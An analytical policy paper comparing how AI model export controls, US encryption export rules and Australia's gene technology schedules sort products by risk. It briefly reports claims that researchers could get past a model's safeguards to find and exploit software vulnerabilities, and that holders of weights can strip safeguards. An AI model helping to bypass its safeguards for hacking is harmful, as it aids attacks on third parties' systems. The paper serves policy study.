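In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau tried to add AI models to the list. Its AI Diffusion Rule created entry 4E091 for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Without them, a model's design and code produce meaningless output. Someone who has the weights can more easily remove the developer's safeguards, and can instantly copy the weights to any country.

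The entry covered the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations, because the Bureau treated training compute as a reasonable proxy for ability. Under the technical notes, training a simple network takes six operations per parameter per training example. If that formula roughly holds for language models, a model with a trillion parameters would reach 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion words or word fragments. Fine-tuning counts as well. The Bureau also anticipated that developers might use one model to write training data for another. If more than a tenth of the operations involved unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to write that data and, unless that model's weights were public, the operations used to train it.

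The entry excluded published weights. It also excluded models made by fine-tuning a published model, as long as the further training used no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher.

The threshold for the other exclusion moved over time. Under the legal text, officials would identify the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights are public), as judged by a set of widely used benchmarks, and estimate how many training operations a developer would need to match it with the most efficient published methods. Any closed model trained with fewer operations was exempt. The Bureau's explanation instead described the exclusion as covering closed models less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model.

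Suppose the estimate is 3 × 10^26 operations (an invented figure). That becomes the effective cut-off in place of 10^26, and a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 is no longer controlled. The cut-off could rise as open models improved, but it would not fall if a researcher published a method that needed only half as many operations, because the text specifies that algorithmic improvements should not lower it. An exporter could apply the test itself, using guidance from the Bureau or technical opinions from the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or could ask the Bureau to classify the model.

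This positive list shrank automatically, an unusual and rather clever solution to list lag. Its flaw was that the exclusion depended on operations, while the Bureau itself believed that closed developers had private methods that got more ability out of the same computing power. A closed model could therefore be better than every open one and still fall below the cut-off.

The reasoning behind the entry is more useful for triage than the 10^26 threshold itself. The Bureau acknowledged that models below the threshold had already shown worrying abilities, so they would have met most risk criteria. It left them out because copies were already stored around the world and foreign suppliers offered them too, so a licence requirement would have achieved nothing. The Bureau's test was whether control would change what an adversary could get, and the answer differs between models even when all of them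 could cause serious harm.

How well this exclusion would work for other regulators depends on the harm. If a criminal can download an equally good model for free, examining the closed one will prevent few ransomware attacks. But a biased screening tool harms the applicants it rejects whether or not a similar open model exists. If the best open model is itself dangerous, the exclusion also exempts less capable closed models just when they have become worth worrying about. The Bureau judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks, and it knew of no open-weight model above 10^26.

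For the models the rule covered, the Bureau would refuse licences by default, except for the United States and 18 partners, such as Japan and Germany. Companies headquartered there could receive weights without a licence, even at sites in most other countries, if they met security conditions. Cloud companies that rented out the computers also had a duty to look into their customers. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, the Bureau added a red flag for firms that help a customer based outside the partner countries train a model of this size. Those firms should ask whether the customer intended to export the model. The rule put no new restrictions on people who used a model remotely through an app or a programming interface.

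On 13 May 2025, two days before the Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, the Bureau announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies. The rule remained in the regulations, however, and companies had to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General to rule on the legal status of the press release. The formal rescission came a year later, in the November 2026 rule on data centres. It reverses the Diffusion Rule's regulatory changes, including the addition of 4E091, and so leaves the Commerce Control List without an entry written for the weights of AI models.

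### Control by letter

By then the government had restricted two models without a list entry. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, the American equivalent of a European authority telling an exporter that its goods need an authorisation. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, including foreigners inside the United States and its own foreign employees. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers could get around the safeguards and use the models for hacking, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

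Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about chips and chip-making equipment bound for China, often as a step towards a public rule, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. Those letters concerned particular customers, whereas this one covered every foreigner in the world. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

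The law firm Mayer Brown points out that much of this was new. One of the legal grounds was the rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The firm thought the public record gave some factual basis for worrying about those users, but found no precedent for basing a worldwide licence requirement on that concern. Commerce had also never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled item. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau had taken the view that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

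In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the evidence it had seen as a narrow trick that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company wrote that the trick had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without it. It also suspected that no provider could make a model perfectly resistant to such methods. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading laboratories.

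Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, and officials may have known things that they didn't share. But if its account is accurate, this is the same problem as in the Australian case. Someone can get past the safeguards of every model on the market in some cases, so that can't explain why the government picked these two. Just Security couldn't explain the choice either, and noted speculation that the administration was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February.

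On 26 June a second letter exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June after a review. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time working with Anthropic on the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). A letter can cover a new model within a day, which no list can do. But in this case the restrictions disrupted customers who were under no suspicion for 18 days, and other developers did not learn which features of a model would bring them a letter.

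As a middle course, Mayer Brown suggests that once officials know which technical parameters worry them, they could publish an entry in 0Y521, a holding category on the Commerce Control List for items the government wants to control before settling on a permanent classification. Developers could then check their own models against that entry, as chip dealers check their chips against 3A090.

A new entry would still do little about open-weight models. The regulations generally don't apply to published technology, and Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls have to act at other points in the supply chain. For now, American officials mainly do this by controlling chips. A developer exporting closed weights must still follow the end-use rules in Part 744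 and might receive a letter requiring a license.

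## Encryption: what export control did when most products met the criterion

Encryption spread through consumer technology in the 1990s and 2000s, so export-control officials have already dealt with a risk criterion that nearly every product met. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Entry 5A002 on the Commerce Control List covers products that encrypt data with a key longer than 56 bits, or an equivalent length for ciphers that don't lock and unlock data with the same key. A computer that tries a billion keys a second would need a little over two years to try every 56-bit key. Each extra bit doubles the work, so trying every 128-bit key, the length common in web browsers, would take the same computer around 10^22 years.

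Export control of encryption is the closest precedent for triaging AI models. Its criterion, key length, is unusually clear because an exporter can read it off a specification. But once browsers, phones and routers all used strong encryption, almost every digital product met the criterion, and it no longer helped officials decide which products to examine. They kept it and spent about 25 years writing exemptions to it.

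### From licences to exemptions

Until the end of 1996, the US government controlled most encryption as a munition. On 30 December the State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) took all cryptographic items off the munitions list, except those designed for military use. The Bureau of Export Administration, renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2002, moved them to the Commerce Control List the same day in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). Exporters still needed a licence for every country except Canada, and officials decided most applications case by case.

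President Clinton said he worried that criminals and others abroad would use encryption to hide what they were doing. He determined that exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" from foreign suppliers, and that officials could not discuss the evidence on availability in public because it was classified. Entry 4E091 later took the opposite approach, exempting open-weight models and less capable closed ones partly because foreigners could already get equivalents.

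Under the 1996 rule, mass-market software could leave the special encryption controls after a one-time review, which could take as little as seven days for products with 40-bit keys. The government also used export permission to influence how companies designed their products. It let them export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to "key recovery", meaning products that let officials with legal authority read the encrypted data without the user's cooperation. Companies had to submit a business plan and renew their permission every six months.

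It dropped that condition for most exports through the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect on 14 January 2000. After a technical review, companies could sell encryption of any key length to individuals, businesses and other non-government buyers everywhere except a few sanctioned countries. They could also sell "retail" products to foreign governments. Officials decided which products were retail using criteria such as how many copies a company sold, how it distributed them and whether customers could modify them. If a company heard nothing for 30 days after submitting a complete request, it could start shipping to non-government buyers. The Bureau said it used the reviews to classify products and "not to delay or deny a proposed transaction".

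The same rule added the Cryptography Note, usually called Note 3, which the Wassenaar countries had agreed. It releases mass-market products from entry 5A002 if they meet these conditions:

- the public can buy the product from stock, without restriction, through ordinary retail channels such as shops or websites
- the user can't easily change the cryptography
- the user can install the product without substantial help from the supplier
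- the maker will give the authorities technical details on request

The note at first covered keys of up to 64 bits, but the current version has no such limit, and none of its remaining conditions concerns the strength of the cipher. Products that qualify move to entries 5A992 and 5D992, and exporters can send them to most countries without a licence. Because nearly every product had the property that defined the control, officials stopped sorting by that property and sorted by how companies sold their products.

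The controls still covered many products that few people think of as encryption products, such as refrigerators and fire alarms. In October 2008 the United States exempted products with "ancillary cryptography" from reviews and reports. The Wassenaar countries agreed in December 2009 to release them from the encryption controls altogether, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) did so in June 2010 by adding Note 4. The note exempted a product if its primary function was not information security, computing, communications, networking or storing information, and the encryption only supported that function. The Bureau defined the primary function as the "obvious, or main, purpose of the item". Its examples of exempt products included games, printers, industrial robots, medical scheduling software and tools for monitoring the weather.

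A product released from the encryption controls could still be covered by another entry on the control list. An exporter of an encrypted camera, for example, had to check the entries for cameras. A refrigerator with encryption matched no other entry, so it was classified as EAR99.

Note 4 lasted seven years. The Wassenaar countries agreed to replace it in December 2016, and the United States made the change on 15 August 2017 through the *Wassenaar Arrangement 2016 Plenary Agreements Implementation* rule. Since then, entry 5A002 has listed the products it covers: those whose primary function is information security, digital communications and networking equipment, computers and other products for storing or processing information, and some products whose built-in encryption would be controlled if sold separately. According to the Bureau, the change kept the scope the same, except that it released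 a few more products that use encryption for a secondary function.

The scope could stay nearly the same because Note 4 had released everything that was not for security, computing or a few other functions. Officials could delete the note and name those functions in the entry instead. This worked only because they could describe the products they still cared about in a sentence or two, which they had practiced for several years under the exemption.

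### License Exception ENC as a triage ladder

Products that remain in the encryption entries after all this would normally need a licence. Most of them avoid it through License Exception ENC, a standing permission with different conditions for different products. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* sets out the details, which amount to a ladder of increasing scrutiny:

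| Product | What the exporter does | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encryption products, such as small office routers | Classifies the product itself and ships immediately, usually listing it in an annual report | Anyone outside the most heavily embargoed countries |
| Products with unpublished ciphers, many encryption chips and code libraries, forensic tools, some network-analysis tools | Sends a classification request and waits 30 days | Anyone outside the most heavily embargoed countries |
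| High-capacity network equipment, custom encryption, penetration tools, codebreaking tools | Sends a classification request, usually waits 30 days, and reports sales twice a year | Mostly non-government buyers, plus governments of close allies for many items |
| The same sensitive products, for other government buyers | Applies for a licence | Whoever the licence names |

Exporters can ship most products that need a classification request to about three dozen friendly countries without waiting 30 days. Companies generally don't have to file anything to send products to their own foreign subsidiaries for internal use.

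The classification request includes a technical questionnaire, which also goes to a reviewer at Fort Meade, Maryland, home of the National Security Agency. If officials don't object within 30 days, the exporter may proceed. Officials can pause this period when they need more information, and they can still ask questions after it ends. If the exporter doesn't answer within 14 days, the Bureau can suspend the exporter's permission for that product.

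Self-classification has existed in this form since the 2010 rule. Before that, even most products of little concern had to wait 30 days for a review. The Bureau replaced the reviews with a one-time company registration, which it has since abolished, and an annual report due on 1 February. In 2010, the report was a spreadsheet listing each product's name, model number, manufacturer, control-list entry, basis for export and type, chosen from a list of 49. Companies need to report each product only once, and a company with nothing new to report sends an email saying so. Resellers can rely on the producer's classification.

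In March 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) removed the annual report for most mass-market products. It also let makers of mass-market chips classify them without a 30-day review, though they still have to report them. Developers who publish encryption source code no longer have to email the government its location. All three changes exclude "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means unpublished ciphers that no recognised standards body has adopted. The rules for products outside the mass market stayed the same, so three years later Braverman and Wong (2024) were still reminding exporters of the February deadline in *Annual self-classification reports and semi-annual reports for encryption hardware, software, or technology*.

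### Three products on the ladder

A messaging app that anyone can download and that encrypts messages with a published 256-bit cipher easily meets the criterion. Note 4 would never have applied to it, because its main function is communication, but it meets the conditions of Note 3, so its developer classifies it as 5D992 and releases it to most of the world without filing anything. In 1997 the same app would almost certainly have needed a licence. In 2002 it would have gone through a technical review, and in 2012 its developer would have registered and listed it in an annual report. A developer that uses a secret cipher of its own invention still has to send in a classification request and wait 30 days.

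The next product is an appliance that companies plug into their networks to monitor traffic. The maker sells it only to businesses and helps to install it, so it probably isn't a mass-market product. If it only records traffic and encrypts its logs, the maker can classify it, ship it immediately and report it the following February. If it profiles users' behaviour and adapts to it in real time, the maker has to submit a classification request and, for most destinations, wait 30 days. If the appliance also runs encrypted links between offices at 250 megabits a second or more, it may count as network infrastructure, and some foreign governments could then buy it only under a licence. The classification depends on functions and speeds that an engineer can check before the sale.

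The last one is a cryptanalysis tool, software written for one customer to break ciphers or recover keys. The developer can't use the mass-market route or classify the tool without the Bureau. It can ship to a private security laboratory in a friendly country as soon as it has submitted its classification request, but it would have to wait 30 days to ship to one in most other countries. Shipping to a government would require a licence, even if the government were an ally (Canada is an exception), and governments are presumably the main customers for such tools.

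The developer also can't rely on the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use the tool on someone else's systems without permission. The same condition applies to penetration tools and to the adaptive version of the network appliance.

### What the exemptions saved

The best public figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2002*. The Bureau received nearly 1,200 review requests that year, covering more than 2,000 encryption items. It reviewed 1,534 products and classified 76% of them, about 1,170, as retail or mass-market, which meant almost anyone could buy them. It also approved 391 licences for other encryption items and technology, such as high-end routers, worth $28.2 million in total. Those licences made up under 5% of the 8,735 it approved for all goods.

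A review that releases three out of four products can still be worthwhile, because it identifies the fourth. But companies waited up to 30 days for a decision, and the Bureau of Industry and Security eventually concluded that it could identify most of the harmless products without reviewing them. In *June 2010 Amendments to the Encryption Provisions of the Export Administration Regulations* (2010), the Bureau predicted that the new rule would cut technical reviews by about 70%. In the rule itself, it predicted that twice-yearly sales reports would fall from 400 a year to fewer than 100, and that applications to export encryption technology would fall by about 60%.

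In 2021, the Bureau expected self-classification submissions to fall by 60%. It had found that 75% of them covered only mass-market products and estimated that 80% of those involved standard cryptography, and 80% of 75% is 60%. It also expected 80% fewer notifications about public source code.

These are the agency's predictions about its own reforms, and there is little published data to check them against. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 says that the Bureau processed about 30,500 licence applications, but its licensing figures don't separate out encryption. The published numbers also measure paperwork, so they can't show how often a review kept a dangerous product away from a hostile buyer.

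### Did the exemptions empty the control?

The control on ordinary products failed at its original purpose. In 1996 the government wanted to stop people abroad from using strong encryption to keep secrets from American authorities, or at least to ensure that officials could recover the key. Today anyone with a phone has strong encryption, and the export rules no longer require key recovery. The Export Law Blog's *BIS Implements Wassenaar's Note 4 Amendment* (2017) called Note 4 a "broad exception to export controls on encryption", and the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls, Reporting Requirements* (2021) described a trend of "slowly and steadily loosening controls". A critic could reasonably say that the Bureau kept the criterion but exempted nearly everything that met it.

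The Bureau replied, in its summary of the 2010 rule, that the exemptions improved national security by limiting detailed reviews to sensitive items. This is the staff-time argument for triage. Officials who no longer review small routers have more time to review codebreaking tools and the equipment that runs a government's network. The Bureau can also still ask for technical details of products that companies classified themselves.

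The reply is convincing about triage but less so about the original purpose. The government largely gave up on keeping strong encryption away from foreigners and kept its controls on large networks, custom systems for governments and tools for attacking other people's data, which may well be the items that matter most. The Bureau did say that the encryption in products covered by Note 4 raised no national security concern, but harmlessness wasn't its only reason for releasing everything else. For the 2000 reforms, it cited electronic commerce and privacy as well as security, and it promised to protect American exporters if the European Union freed its own trade in encryption. Messaging apps are as useful to criminals as they were in 1996, so the case for releasing them has to be that controlling them is too burdensome or achieves too little.

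AI regulators would need to distinguish between these two reasons. They can ignore a harmless model, but if a model is dangerous and control would be futile, they may still want to warn hospitals, watch for misuse or fund better defences.

### Where the analogy with AI models holds

Parts of the encryption system would transfer fairly easily to AI. An annual self-classification report takes a company little work and gives officials a list of what exists, which they need before they can sort the products. An AI regulator could ask each provider for one spreadsheet row per model, giving its size and training compute, whether its weights are public, and which dangerous abilities the provider has tested for. Downstream firms that don't alter the model could rely on the developer's row, as router resellers rely on the manufacturer's classification. The regulator could then reserve detailed review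 for a short list of worrying features, and require licenses only for certain combinations of product and customer.

The system also shows that a regulator can keep a broad criterion without giving every product the same scrutiny. Australia's proposed guardrails had no equivalent of the encryption system's lower tiers. Encryption exporters can tell from the rules which tier applies to them, whereas Anthropic learned from a letter that it needed a licence for Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

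But the lower tiers took a long time to build. Routine reviews for most mass-market products ended fourteen years after the 1996 transfer, and it took another eleven years before most of those products stopped needing a report. At that pace, AI regulators would still be reviewing today's models long after people had stopped using them.

### Where it breaks

A cipher has one function, which its maker knows before selling it. Anyone can look up the key length, and engineers can check a product against published test data. A 256-bit cipher does the same job in a bank's software and in a game. Researchers sometimes find that a cipher is weaker than its key length suggests, but that makes messages encrypted with it easier for intelligence agencies to read, so the export rules for that cipher are stricter than necessary.

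General-purpose AI models, by contrast, tend to turn out more capable than they seemed at release. Users write better instructions, connect the model to other software or fine-tune it, and keep finding abilities that the developers' pre-release tests missed. A classification that was right on the day of release may therefore be too lenient six months later.

License Exception ENC assumes that a product's controlled features rarely change after classification. A company must submit a new classification request if it changes the cryptography or certain other technical features, such as encrypted throughput, but not for ordinary patches and upgrades. This is sensible for a router, because a patch to its menus doesn't change its cipher. But an update to an AI model may change any or all of its abilities, and those abilities may grow in practice without an update.

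The two notes don't transfer well either. Note 4 depended on a product's primary function, and a general-purpose model doesn't have one. If a regulator accepted the developer's description ("a helpful assistant") as the primary function, the test would exempt the models that should worry the regulator most, because skill at hacking or biology is usually a side effect of training a model to be good at many things. Encryption in a refrigerator only supports the cooling, whereas a criminal can use a model's hacking ability on its own.

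Note 3 fits somewhat better, but its conditions would have an odd effect. A popular chatbot would probably qualify for the exemption, because the public can get it easily and can't change the underlying model, even though a dangerous ability matters more when hundreds of millions of people can use it. An open-weight model would fail the condition that users can't easily change how the product works, since anyone with the weights and some skill can fine-tune it. So a mass-market exemption for AI would favour closed models, whereas entry 4E091 favoured open ones.

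The 30-day wait also depends on quick tests. An encryption reviewer can compare a questionnaire with a list of ciphers and speeds within 30 days. If a thorough evaluation of an AI model takes three months, the deadline would pass before the evaluators finished, and the model would be released by default. A regulator could use the 30 days to decide which models deserve a full evaluation, but would then need the power to delay those models or restrict them after release. The encryption rules offer only a limited version of this power. Officials can ask for more technical information at any time, but they normally have no reason to expect a cipher to gain new capabilities.

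## Gene technology in Australia: a general ban with exempt and low-risk schedules

Australia's gene technology law has combined a broad ban with lists of exemptions from the beginning, whereas the encryption controls gained their exemptions over about 25 years. Under the Gene Technology Act 2000, which came into force in June 2001, anyone who works with a genetically modified organism (GMO) commits an offence unless the work falls into one of a few permitted categories. Most GMO work does, because the Australian Government's *Gene Technology Regulations 2001* (2001) list many kinds that need no licence.

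The Gene Technology Regulator, an official supported by the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator (OGTR), runs the scheme. Its starting point, a general ban, resembles the Australian government's 2024 proposal to regulate every general-purpose AI model, but gene technology law included a way for most work to proceed.

### A ban triggered by the technique

The Act defines gene technology broadly, as any technique for modifying genes or other genetic material, and it applies as soon as somebody uses one. This is known as a process trigger. Canada uses a product trigger, under which officials check whether the finished organism has new traits. If a breeder made wheat drought-tolerant by crossing it with a hardy relative, and an engineer achieved the same tolerance by inserting a gene, the Australian Act would cover only the engineer's wheat. A government review of the scheme favoured keeping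 the process trigger, partly because it lets officials monitor products that have no history of safe use (Yusoff 2025, *Regulating High-Risk Technologies*).

The ban covers "dealings" with GMOs, which the Act defines as experimenting with, making, breeding, propagating, growing, importing, transporting or disposing of a GMO, or using it to manufacture something else. Possessing, supplying or using a GMO in the course of any of these activities also counts. A courier who drives modified seeds between two universities is dealing with them, and so is a farmer who destroys a modified crop that he never meant to grow. According to the OGTR's *Operations of the Gene Technology Regulator Annual Report 2024–25* (2025), the Regulator issued two temporary licences that year so that people who had accidentally acquired unauthorised modified maize or soybeans could legally dispose of them.

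We can tell little about risk from the fact that someone used gene technology, just as we can tell little from the fact that an AI model is general-purpose. Both a yeast that makes vanilla flavouring and a modified plague bacterium involve gene technology. But it is usually easy to establish whether someone used it, and the Act doesn't sort cases on that basis. It sorts them using schedules, which are lists at the back of the regulations.

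### Outside the Act altogether

Two schedules exclude things from the Act's scope. Schedule 1A lists techniques that don't count as gene technology, including in vitro fertilisation, some kinds of cell fusion, natural processes that involve no modified material, and the use of radiation or chemicals to cause mutations. Plant breeders have for decades used radiation to cause many random mutations and then selected the plants they liked. The resulting plants are unregulated, while a plant with a single inserted gene starts out under the ban, so the boundary seems to depend more on how familiar a technique is than on any measurement of its risk.

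Schedule 1 lists organisms that don't count as GMOs despite the use of gene technology. One entry covers an animal that has received a DNA vaccine, if the vaccine can't give rise to an infectious agent. Another covers the descendants of a GMO that inherited none of the modified traits. The last two entries each name a single bacterial strain. A short companion list, Schedule 1B, names organisms that do count as GMOs, to settle doubts about some kinds of gene editing.

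### Exempt dealings

Schedule 2 lists dealings that are regulated in principle but exempt from licensing. Most are routine laboratory work in which a researcher puts a gene into a well-understood microbe or cell. The recipient is called the host, and the piece of DNA or the virus that carries the gene in is called the vector.

The schedule lists approved hosts and vectors in a table with ten rows. The first row includes *E. coli* K12, a widely used laboratory strain of gut bacterium, and a few similar strains. Researchers can pair these with certain viruses that infect only bacteria, or with a "non-conjugative plasmid", a ring of DNA that can't transfer itself to another bacterium. The exemption covers a host only with a vector from the same row. Researchers can use baker's yeast with any vector. The only cholera bacterium in the table is one named strain that vaccine makers weakened.

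An approved pair isn't enough, because the inserted DNA matters too. The main conditions are that:

- the DNA comes from an organism with no history of causing disease, or scientists understand it well enough to show that it probably won't make the host or vector more harmful
- it doesn't code for a strong toxin, meaning one for which the dose that kills half the test animals is under 100 micrograms per kilogram of body weight
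- any viral sequence in it can't restore the vector's ability to copy itself, or produce an infectious agent without extra genes
- no vessel holds more than 25 litres of the culture

The work also can't involve intentionally releasing the organism into the environment.

Under the regulations, a researcher can check these conditions and start work without reporting to the Regulator. The regulations set no expiry date and don't require a certified laboratory. Institutions can be stricter. The University of Adelaide, for example, requires its biosafety committee to confirm that a dealing is exempt, according to its *GMO Dealings* page.

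### Notifiable low risk dealings

The next stream covers notifiable low risk dealings (NLRDs), which need a committee's assessment but no licence. Schedule 3 lists them in two parts, according to the level of physical containment the laboratory must provide. The levels run from PC1, for the least risky organisms, to PC4, which has the strictest controls on buildings and working practices.

Part 1 lists work that may take place at PC1. It covers work with modified laboratory mice, rats, rabbits and guinea pigs, unless the change gives the animal an advantage in surviving or reproducing, or makes it produce an infectious agent. It also covers work with some disabled viruses that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

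Part 2 lists work that needs at least PC2, including work with most other modified animals, modified plants, and hosts that aren't in the exempt table but have no history of causing disease. Some work with disease-causing microbes is also listed, if scientists understand the modification and it is unlikely to make the microbe more harmful. Work with microbes in Risk Group 3 of the Australian and New Zealand laboratory safety standard, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, needs PC3.

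The entries in Schedule 3 are much more general than those in the exempt table. One entry covers any host and vector that have never caused disease, so officials didn't have to name every harmless fungus. This reduces the over-inclusion typical of exemption lists, but somebody has to judge whether a project fits the description.

That job belongs to an institutional biosafety committee, a group of experts that a university, hospital or company sets up or borrows from another organisation. According to Yusoff, the Regulator's guidance calls for at least one member from outside the organisation. The researcher submits a written proposal, and the committee decides whether the dealing is of a kind listed in Part 1 or 2. This is a narrower question than whether the dealing is safe, although some entries require a judgement about risk. For instance, a committee may have to decide whether a change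 is "unlikely to increase the capacity of the host or vector to cause harm". The regulations give examples of changes that fail this test, such as one that adds a new host species or makes a microbe spread more easily.

The committee's record of assessment identifies the work, the entry it matches, the people with suitable training and the appropriate facilities. The work has to match the record, and an inspector can ask to see a copy. The reporting form also requires precise detail. Under the OGTR's *Classification of Notifiable Low Risk Dealings (NLRDs)*, for example, a form for work with certain disabled retroviruses is incomplete unless it states which of two listed safety features applies.

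The organisation then reports the dealing to the Regulator by the 30 September after the end of the financial year in which the committee assessed it. Australia's financial year starts on 1 July, so the Regulator might not hear about a project assessed on 1 July 2025 until 30 September 2026, almost fifteen months later. The Regulator can ask for more information at any time. Permission lasts five years from the assessment, and a researcher who wants to continue has to go back to the committee.

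### The override in Part 3

Broad entries sometimes cover dangerous work. "A dealing involving a genetically modified plant" is a complete entry in Part 2, and on its own it would include a plant engineered to produce an infectious virus. Part 3 of Schedule 3 lists 19 kinds of dealing that are *not* notifiable low risk dealings, including work on that plant, which therefore needs a licence. The OGTR's *Types of dealings with GMOs classified as Notifiable Low Risk Dealings (NLRDs)* (2019) states that work matching an entry in Part 3 loses low-risk status, even if it also fits a low-risk entry.

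Some entries in Part 3 concern the organism. Work on any microbe in Risk Group 4, the most dangerous group, needs a licence regardless of the modification. Others concern the modification, including most cloning of genes for strong toxins, and gene drives, which make offspring more likely than usual to inherit a particular stretch of DNA. A gene-drive mouse in a locked laboratory needs a licence even if the inherited DNA only changes the colour of its fur. Still others concern what people do with the organism, such as growing more than 25 litres in a vessel outside a certified large-scale facility, or putting a GMO (other than some modified human cells) into a person.

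Part 3 settles which entry applies when work fits more than one. It isn't a complete list of what needs a licence, because work that matches no entry in the schedules needs one too. Without an order of priority, a researcher could choose the most lenient entry that fitted, and the committee would have to argue about which one described the work best. Any AI exemption list with even fairly general entries would need a similar rule. Otherwise, the cybersecurity entry on the Australian Information Industry Association's proposed whitelist might exempt a tool whose main capability is breaking into other people's computers.

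### Licences, and what happens on release

Everything else needs a licence from the Regulator, apart from emergencies and a small register of GMOs with a long record under licence. The Act has separate licences for contained work and for intentional release into the environment. In both cases a biosafety committee reviews the application first. The Regulator's staff then prepare a risk assessment and risk management plan, typically 40 to 80 pages according to Yusoff, and the Regulator decides whether the plan can protect people and the environment. The analysis never considers possible economic benefits, Yusoff notes.

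The Regulator has 90 working days to decide on a licence for contained work. It has 150 for a field trial with limits and controls, or 170 if the trial may pose a significant risk, and 255 for any other release, such as selling a crop to farmers. Days spent waiting for information from the applicant don't count. The Regulator must consult a technical committee, state governments, several federal agencies and the public on every release licence, and it consults the technical committee twice on a commercial release.

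Exempt and low-risk status both end when somebody intentionally releases the organism. A modified canola plant that was an NLRD in a PC2 greenhouse needs a release licence before a researcher can plant it in a field, even though its genes are the same. According to the University of Adelaide, a clinical trial likewise needs a release licence if participants could shed or transmit the GMO and a contained licence if they could not, though some treatments that modify a patient's own cells outside the body need no licence.

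The register is the only ordinary way for a released GMO to stop needing a licence. In 2024–25 the Regulator added the first large-scale field crop, a canola that tolerates the weedkiller glyphosate and had been under a commercial licence for more than 20 years.

### Three projects, classified

A student wants to copy a petunia's pigment gene in *E. coli* K12, using an ordinary non-conjugative plasmid and a one-litre flask. The dealing is exempt because the host and vector are in the same row of the exempt table, petunias don't cause disease and the gene makes no toxin. If a company grew the same bacteria in a 100-litre tank in a certified large-scale facility, the work would be a notifiable low risk dealing (NLRD). If the student kept the same strain of *E. coli* but replaced the petunia gene with the one for botulinum toxin, which is lethal in tiny doses, the override would apply and the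 university would need a licence.

Switching off a gene in laboratory mice to study diabetes is an NLRD at PC1. If the change made the mice better at surviving or breeding, the work would move to PC2. In February 2025 the Florey Institute, a brain research centre in Melbourne, received a licence to study mice with an inherited prion disease. Prions are misfolded proteins that can pass an illness from one animal to another, so the Part 3 entry on animals that produce infectious agents presumably applied.

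The bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* causes skin infections and blood poisoning. Deleting a well-understood gene from it is an NLRD at PC2 if researchers expect the deletion to weaken the bacterium. In March 2025, the University of Adelaide received a licence to make a modified strain produce a "virulence factor", a substance that helps a microbe cause disease. Part 3 generally requires a licence to add such a factor to a microbe outside the exempt table, and also requires one if a modification would make an infection harder to treat. Researchers who add a gene for antibiotic resistance, a common way of marking modified bacteria, therefore have to check whether doctors rely on that antibiotic.

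Which of the three results applies depends on facts that a biologist can usually establish before starting: the strain, the origin and function of the DNA, the size of the vessel and the type of room. By contrast, under Australia's proposed AI principles, developers would have needed to give answers that depended on their customers.

### How much work the schedules save

The OGTR's annual report gives these figures:

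| Stream | Who decides before work starts | New in 2024–25 | Current at 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt dealing | Usually the researcher, or the institution's committee | Not reported | Not reported |
| NLRD | Biosafety committee | 751 | 3,077 |
| Contained licence | Regulator | 32 | 172 |
| Release licence | Regulator | 12 | 66 |

In 2024–25 the Regulator approved 44 licence applications and was notified of 751 projects that committees had already assessed. Over the five years to June 2025, it issued 141 licences and received 3,848 notifications, about 27 for each licence. Without Schedule 3, each notified project would have needed its own risk assessment, and the Regulator would have issued about 18 times as many licences in 2024–25. The workload wouldn't have grown that much, because another mouse modified for diabetes research is quicker to assess than a new vaccine, and some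 researchers would have given up. But the 18-fold figure leaves out exempt work, which may well be the largest category.

Instead of checking each low-risk project, the Regulator certifies the laboratories where the work takes place (2,309 in June 2025) and accredits organisations (221). In 2024–25 it approved 422 changes to certificates and inspected 128 certified facilities, about one in eighteen. One certificate can support many projects over several years, so certifying a laboratory takes less effort than checking them individually, but this works only if the laboratory is what makes the projects safe.

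Like the encryption figures, these numbers measure paperwork. They can't show how often committees misclassified projects, although the Regulator did assess 98 reports of possible breaches that year. The regulations set no fee for a licence application, but the government has committed to making users pay part of the scheme's costs (OGTR, 2026). If licences become expensive and committee assessments don't, institutions will have a financial reason to see their work as low-risk.

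### The British alternative: assess each project

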